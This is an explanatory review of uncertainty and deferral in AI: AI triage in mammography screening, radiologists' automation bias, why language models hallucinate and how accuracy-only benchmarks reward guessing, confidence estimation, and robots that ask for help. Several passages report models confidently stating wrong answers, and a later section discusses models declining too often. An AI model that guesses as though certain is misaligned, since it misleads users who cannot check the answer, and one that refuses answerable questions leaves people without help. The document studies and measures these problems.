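A local record may also fall within the range of a model's training data. London's heat in July 2022 was unprecedented there, but global training data include many hotter days from other places. These results therefore can't show how the models would handle weather unlike anything in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues leave that question open, particularly for cyclones and extreme rainfall. They recommend a more direct test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain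 the model and check whether it can still predict them.

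## Breast screening: deciding which scans go to a radiologist

A breast screening programme has to decide who looks at each scan, whereas a weather centre can publish its probabilities and leave the decisions to growers and health services. Most women screened are healthy, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In much of Europe two radiologists read every scan, and in the UK a third may be called in when they disagree. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. A programme would save a lot of their time if it could identify which scans need fewer readers.

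### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a fixed rule in which a software-generated risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

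ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises two earlier analyses, which found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Reading 1,000 scans twice takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If every scan was read either once or twice, about 880 were read once and 120 twice.

The main risk of removing so many second readings is that radiologists miss more cancers, which appear later. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final figures.

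| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to the rate in the other group was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just within the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, so the AI group narrowly passed as "no worse". The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate. The news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

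The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Including interval cancers, the totals are about 420 and 355, although two random groups of the same size should have had about the same number. The comparison group probably had about 65 more cancers that were still undetected after two years. Finding such cancers early may have helped some women, but some of the cancers might never have caused trouble, and detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless cancers are probably not the main explanation.

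The trial tested the risk score and the marks together. If the marks helped radiologists find more cancers, they could have made up for any missed without a second reader. A programme that adopted the triage without the marks might therefore find fewer cancers.

### Risk and uncertainty

A risk score ranks scans by how likely they are to show cancer, while an uncertainty estimate gives how likely an answer is to be wrong. If three scans have calibrated cancer probabilities of 2%, 50% and 98%, the third has the highest risk, but the second has the highest uncertainty. A model that answered "no cancer" for the first and "cancer" for the third would have a 2% chance of being wrong on each.

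MASAI used a risk score, so both the 98% scan and the 50% scan get a second reader. This is reasonable, because a second opinion is worth more when cancer is likely. Very high probabilities are also rare in screening, so most of the riskier scans are also uncertain.

The score may not be a probability. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns trainees that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. A single score also has no margin of error. If a scan from an unfamiliar machine got a low score for no good reason, MASAI's rule would give it one reader, the same as an ordinary low-risk scan. A separate uncertainty estimate could send it to two readers, but only if the estimate flagged the scan as unfamiliar.

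### Learning to defer

Another approach is to ask who is more likely to be right about a particular scan. Researchers call this learning to defer, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave it a practical training method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The system has two parts. A classifier gives a diagnosis, h(x), for each scan x. A rejector, r(x), outputs 0 to keep the scan and 1 to pass it to a person, whose answer is m. The combined loss on one scan is

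(1 − r(x)) × loss from h(x) + r(x) × loss from m.

One of the two terms is always zero, so the system pays only for the mistakes of whoever made the decision. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate of the person and machine together. To minimise it, the rejector should defer when

chance that the person is right about x > chance that the classifier is right about x.

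The right-hand side is an ordinary uncertainty estimate. The left-hand side requires data on the person's past answers. Chow's reject option does not use this data because it assigns the same penalty to every referral. A rule that leaves out the person's errors can do harm. For example, suppose a model and a radiologist each read the same 1,000 scans.

| | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|
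| 200 scans where the model is least certain | 60 | 80 |
| Other 800 scans | 40 | 16 |
| All 1,000 scans | 100 | 96 |

Although the radiologist is slightly better overall, deferring the 200 uncertain scans gives 120 errors, 40 from the model and 80 from the radiologist, which is more than either would make working alone. Those scans might show dense breast tissue, which hides tumours from both. With enough radiologists, it would be better to let the model keep the 200 hard scans and defer the other 800, for a total of 76 errors. If the radiologist has time for only 200 scans, picking them at random from the easier 800 would save about six errors compared with using the model alone.

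Training a network directly on this loss is difficult because an error count jumps between 0 and 1, which leaves no slope for training to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace the loss with a smooth substitute. They add "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses, and the network learns to choose it for the kinds of case the expert tends to get right. They prove that minimising the substitute leads to the best possible deferral rule if the network is flexible enough to represent it.

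*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) describes an optional setting that gives the classifier less credit for cases the expert already gets right. This pushes the classifier and the expert to specialise, but the proof no longer applies. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to choosing between several experts.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) examines how much performance developers can lose by training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. A small classifier trained alone spreads its limited capacity over all cases instead of concentrating it on the ones people get wrong. The paper also studies how to train with fewer human answers, since experts' time is expensive.

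### CoDoC

Hospitals can rarely retrain the products they buy, because regulators approve a fixed version. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, therefore designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) as an addition to an existing model. CoDoC learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease in each past case, but it never uses the image.

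CoDoC uses these to estimate how reliable the model and the clinician were at each score, and it defers to the clinician where the clinician was more reliable. The model usually decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between. The score runs from 0 for "certainly no disease" to 1 for "certainly disease", like a risk score, but CoDoC uses it to judge whose answer is more uncertain. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for this, because CoDoC learns from what happened to patients with similar scores.

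Few women in any screening dataset have cancer, so the estimate at any one score is unreliable, and CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. On large datasets, smoothing worked about as well as searching for the best cut-offs, but it worked better on a small one.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two settings of CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading.

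| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading of every scan | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the second setting, the number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded specificities give a reduction closer to 20%.

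The researchers count the first setting's specificity as no worse because they allow a margin of five percentage points, but a one-point fall means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women. The higher sensitivity finds about one extra cancer per 2,000 women, so each extra cancer comes with nearly 20 extra false alarms. Some programmes might accept that trade, but it makes the setting less attractive than it first appears.

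CoDoC also did well with a different model on American mammograms. It raised specificity from the single reader's 84.5% to 90.9% and more than halved the number of readings, with no loss of sensitivity. But only about 30 women in that test set had cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by three points.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, the researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. It improved specificity over the AI alone by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them, but brought no improvement for the two most accurate. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. This still barely helped those two systems. The radiologists were not sufficiently better than the AI in any range of scores, so no rule based on the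 score could have gained much by deferring to them. A clinic could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

The advantage can also differ between places. Dvijotham and colleagues' first mammogram model did worse at an American site that had supplied none of its training data. After learning from local cases, CoDoC compensated by deferring more often. It beat both the model and the clinicians there, even with only 40 local cases. This works only if the local cases have known outcomes, which can take years to collect in cancer screening.

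All of these results come from historical records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the work "purely theoretical" and states that nobody tested it in a clinic. CoDoC would also give the model more responsibility than MASAI did. At 0.7 readings per woman, no radiologist would see the scans of about two-thirds of the women, so no person could catch a cancer that the model confidently missed in those scans.

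The simulations also used opinions that radiologists had recorded while reading ordinary lists of mostly normal scans. If CoDoC removed the easy scans, cancers would be much more common among the rest. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may subconsciously change how readily radiologists flag a scan. A rule based on their old error rates could then send them the wrong scans.

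*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested part of this with real readers. AI replaced the second reader in past British screenings of 50,000 women, and 22 people read the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The final decisions were no less accurate than those of two human readers, within a five-point margin. In this design, the first radiologist still read every scan.

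### When radiologists follow bad advice

Learning to defer assumes that the person's answer is independent of the machine's. This assumption fails if the radiologist sees the machine's output, because people tend to accept such output without checking it enough (automation bias).

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists rated correctly.

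| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that experience only partly protects radiologists from automation bias. It can't show how often the bias causes errors in practice, because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would buy one that was wrong 30% of the time.

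In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers, who assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking explains the drop, since the readers looked less closely. But their fixation rate fell by only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which seems too small to account for losing nearly half their sensitivity.

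Blind obedience to the AI doesn't explain all of the results either. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% when working alone to 39% with the AI, though they still wrongly flagged most of these cases. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked areas of a normal scan with scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had flagged that scan when working alone, and two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of the fall in sensitivity as well.

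Automation bias matters most for scans with low scores. If the software scores a cancer too low under a rule like MASAI's, only one radiologist reads the scan, probably without a mark to draw attention to the cancer. MASAI's overall sensitivity still rose, so the help that radiologists got on other cancers must have outweighed this effect. A programme could limit the risk by giving a random sample of low-score scans to a second radiologist who does not see the AI's output. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's, which would help with every scan.

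### When radiologists discount good advice

People can also give an accurate AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never used, did improve their accuracy.

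The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes.

First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26, where 1 would be full weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's output is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The probability should then rise to 94%, but at a weight of 0.26 the odds only double, and the radiologist ends up at about 67%.

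Second, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition and the AI outputs 30% for one patient. By itself, that is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already seen a large shadow for which the AI would usually output 60%, then 30% is evidence against it. In 22.5% of the readings, accounting for this overlap would have reversed whether the AI's output should raise or lower the radiologist's estimate.

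These mistakes are compatible with automation bias. A radiologist who always moves part of the way towards the AI will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong, and Dratsch's and Taib's experiments concentrate on cases where it is wrong. The format of the AI's output may also matter. Dratsch's readers saw a definite category, and according to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Agarwal's radiologists did see probabilities, and the uncertain ones made their readings worse. Showing people uncertainty is therefore not enough if they can't combine it with what they already know.

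For one common finding, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should decide each case. Even when they weighted missed cases extremely heavily, the best policy involved a radiologist in only about half the cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. The study used chest X-rays and an algorithm from 2019, and the radiologists had no long period of practice or feedback in which to learn how it behaved. Mammogram readers with years of experience of one system might combine the evidence better.

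The result supports hiding the model's output from radiologists when they read deferred scans, which would also make their errors more like the ones that CoDoC learned from. But radiologists who receive only deferred scans would still know that the model was uncertain about all of them. To avoid this, a programme could mix in some scans that the model would have decided alone. The radiologists' answers on those scans would also help the programme check whether the model is still accurate enough to decide them.

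## Language models that guess instead of saying they do not know

Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday usually has nothing to check the answer against, unlike a radiologist, who can check software's answer against the scan. It therefore matters whether the chatbot declines when it has no reliable answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

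A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers call the plausible falsehoods it produces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace them to the statistics of learning from text and the way developers score their models.

### Why training on text produces false statements

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only how likely each statement is. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will produce some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

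Their proof uses the model as a classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible wrong answers), and an error otherwise. They test this classifier on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and show that

share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible wrong answers) − calibration gap.

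The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model and the real text produce statements above the threshold. It is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose the text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, so its error rate on the even mix is 50%. The calibration gap is zero, so the model must be wrong at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

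To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method of counting the facts that appear exactly once. If a collection contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, and 2,000 people's birthdays are mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions would concern somebody new. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

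Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models have also often invented book and article references, although most real references appear many times in training data.

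The theorem does not prove that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The definition of a fact can also be odd. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

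### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. They judge the result mainly by tests that count correct answers. On these tests, a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose their data and methods, which leads models to guess rather than say they don't know.

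OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions if zero, one or three points were deducted for each wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
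| Score, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, which gave two more right answers per 100 questions but also 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would have reversed the ranking. With a penalty of one point per error, even the more careful model would have scored higher by declining every question.

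### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The instructions would give a confidence target, t, and state that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target.

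For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so it should decline. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. When t is 0, errors carry no penalty and the model should always guess.

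This is Chow's reject option with a rejection cost of 1 − t. Some school exams have also long deducted marks for wrong answers. The new part is giving the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess more readily on a quiz and abstain more often on questions about a medicine. Without a stated penalty, a model that often guesses and one that often abstains can each be best under some scoring rule, and developers have to argue about which rule is right.

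Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA under different instructions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

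The two runs also show how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. Without the instruction to guess, 43% of its answers were right. With it, the model gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about six more right ones, so it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. The model evidently had some usable estimate of its own reliability.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

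A user can get that estimate as a number in several ways. The most direct is to use the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But this also measures uncertainty about wording. A model might be certain that a treaty dates from 1912 and still split its probability evenly between "1912" and "It was signed in 1912", which gives each answer 50%. Some companies also don't release these probabilities.

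Another way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more text from a model that has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Measurements partly support this objection. In the four models studied in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the calibration gap was 16 to 27 percentage points for stated confidence, compared with 3 to 11 for token probabilities after recalibration. But stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the recalibrated probabilities, so it contains some information that the probabilities lack.

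A third method asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "1912" and "It was signed in 1912" count as one answer. The spread across the groups is called semantic entropy, and the formula is

entropy = −(sum over groups of share × log₂ share).

If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. Ten matching answers give 0 bits, and ten different ones give about 3.3. Grouping the answers fixes the problem with wording but requires ten answers instead of one. Entropy is also misleading for questions with many right answers. A model asked to name a river in France could give ten different correct answers.

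Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to predict whether its answer is right. The model has to generate only one answer per question, and the probe may detect signals that don't appear in the text. But a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of training questions with known answers, and it can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

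### Errors that the model repeats

All these methods have trouble detecting a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly. If a misconception appears on thousands of web pages, the model may give it a high token probability, state it confidently and repeat it in all ten samples. A probe is more likely to detect it because the probe's training labels come from outside the model, but only if the model's activations for this falsehood differ from those for true statements.

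Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study provides data for estimating how common such errors are. They asked four leading models each SimpleQA question twice, then had each model judge whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained. The table shows the results for prompts that did not state a scoring rule, as percentages of 4,326 questions. Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its published score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

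| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already declined about a third of the questions when giving a single answer, which may have filtered out many of its less certain guesses and left errors that it made consistently.

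More samples would catch some of the remaining errors. A model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers will sometimes give the wrong one twice in a row, but it is unlikely to do so ten times in a row. If it gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, however, ten samples will usually agree. Only an outside source, such as a search engine or a person who knows the subject, can then reveal the mistake.

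### Calibration before and after later training

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, had made the calibration worse. This fits the theory, because pretraining favours accurate probabilities and reinforcement learning rewards something else. According to a research review in *I-CALM* (2026), training on human feedback can also make a model's stated confidence more exaggerated.

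More recent work suggests the damage depends on what the later training rewards. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for justified confidence and penalties for confident errors. After this training, the model gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The pretrained model already contained the signal it needed, and training improved how the model put it into words.

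The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 were still badly overconfident. When the instructions set a confidence target of 75% or 90%, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score at the 75% target means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A calibrated model that followed the instructions would get more than 75% right, because it would answer only when it was at least 75% confident.

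Calibration alone would not stop hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a calibrated model can still give false answers with low confidence, and some users will ignore the warning.

### Abstention and error rates in late 2026

The best recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and neither gains nor loses for declining to answer. The net score is reported on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

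Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the original version, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

The published accuracy and net score are enough to work out the rest.

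| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, original test | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, new test | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The newer model got more questions right and made half as many errors on a harder test, but the drop in errors does not seem to come from declining more often. It still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly.

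Google's Gemini 4 models guess much less often. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 4%, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate". The three highest net scores, the lowest of them 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Argon's is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means Argon got at most about two-thirds of the questions right, and its accuracy must therefore be lower than Fable's.

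A low hallucination rate is therefore not very informative by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the next lowest rate at 8%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Developers' system cards, the test reports they publish with new models, show more mixed results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of hard questions in 12 languages and got 12.1% wrong. In July, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

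Outsiders can't always interpret these reports. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test.

### Whether capable models learn this by themselves

Some of this evidence supports the view that better models will learn to handle uncertainty without added mechanisms. GPT-5-mini mostly held back answers that would have been wrong, without a separate detector. The best net score rose from about 0 to 67 in roughly a year. Reasoning might also help. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than models that answered immediately, perhaps because the extra steps let them detect when they lacked the answer.

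But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined to answer, so the ability to reason does not guarantee that a model will decline when it does not know. Greater knowledge does not guarantee this either. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI suggests that a model that knows less can find it easier to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

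Training seems able to teach a model when to decline, but developers have to reward it for declining, and size alone will not make up for a test that rewards guessing. Separate checks were also still useful in early 2026. When the instructions stated the penalty, the two-answer check raised all four leading models' scores at every penalty tested. With a one-point penalty, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 18 to 30. Asking twice should have helped much less if the models had already been making full use of their own uncertainty. Newer models may make somewhat better use of their uncertainty, but finding out would require repeating the test on them.

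### When declining makes a model less useful

A model that responds "I don't know" to half of its questions will annoy people, particularly when it could have answered some of them. With the two-answer check, Gemini 3 Pro gave about ten fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, which gave seven fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, the break-even point is about a quarter. The check would probably be worthwhile for a pharmacist using either model, but might not be for a pub quiz team.

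Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than its predecessor, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

A model with web search can look something up when it is unsure, before it declines to answer. Both OpenAI's original SimpleQA comparison and AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall, so error rates may be lower in everyday use with search. But some questions have no answer online, and a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

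An unsure chatbot can also do more than refuse to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that it should ask for missing information, and explain why it is unsure and what would settle the matter. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each confidently invented a different expansion. A one-line question about where the user had seen the abbreviation could have led to the right answer.

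These replies are harder to score than ones that are right, wrong or "I don't know", which may be why the proposed rule leaves them out. The rule also depends on somebody stating the target, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one. Until they do, the developer sets one level of caution for everybody, even though mistakes matter much more to some users than to others.

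## Language-model planners and agents that estimate when they will fail

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method by which a robot asks a person for help when more than one next step seems plausible. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot guesses, it may put the metal bowl in the microwave.

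A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the model which option is right and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score. This avoids scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.

KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks from the list, or stops the robot if the right step is missing.

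### Setting the threshold

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example tasks, labelled the right option in each, and recorded the score the model gave that option. For a target rate of 85%, the basic method uses the 60th lowest of these 400 scores as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as in COMPOSER's test, the right option for a new task from the same source scores below that threshold at most 60 times in 401, or 15% of the time. They used a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% confident of achieving the target rate with the particular 400 tasks they had drawn.

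Suppose the threshold is 0.12, and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.33 to the metal one and very little to anything else. Two options score above the threshold, so the robot asks which to use. If the person had mentioned the plastic bowl, the scores might have been 0.94 and 0.02, and the robot would have gone ahead. But if the model gave 0.91 to the metal bowl and 0.05 to the plastic one, the robot would heat the metal bowl without asking. The threshold limits how often such errors happen, but it can't identify the tasks in which they happen.

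Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. The model was told only some of those preferences.

| | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
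| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |

Letting the robot ask questions cut its failure rate on kitchen tasks from 49% to 24%. The robot met its target rate for choosing plans but completed tasks at a lower rate, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan, such as dropped objects. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined probability reaches a set level, the robot had to ask questions in 81% of kitchen tasks to choose plans equally well.

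The kitchen figures are weaker evidence that KnowNo asked about the right tasks. A robot that asked about a random 67% of them, and got the right plan each time, would also have chosen correctly about 87% of the time (67% + 33% × 62%). This comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo because its user can only pick from the list. Some of KnowNo's failures may also have been harmless stops. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot doing ordinary chores might ask much less often.

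KnowNo needs more help to meet its guarantee when it uses a worse model. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B, it still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help with 86% of the tasks.

### When the tasks change

The guarantee holds only while new tasks resemble the 400 examples. Suppose the robot moves to a home where people ask for "the usual cup", and the right option scores below 0.12 in 40% of tasks. The robot can then choose correctly at most 60% of the time, and nothing in the software detects the change. The robot may also ask fewer questions than before if the model gives the wrong cup a high score.

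Ren and colleagues suggest collecting new examples in the user's home. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That seems reasonable for a household robot, though someone would have to repeat the work whenever the household's habits changed.

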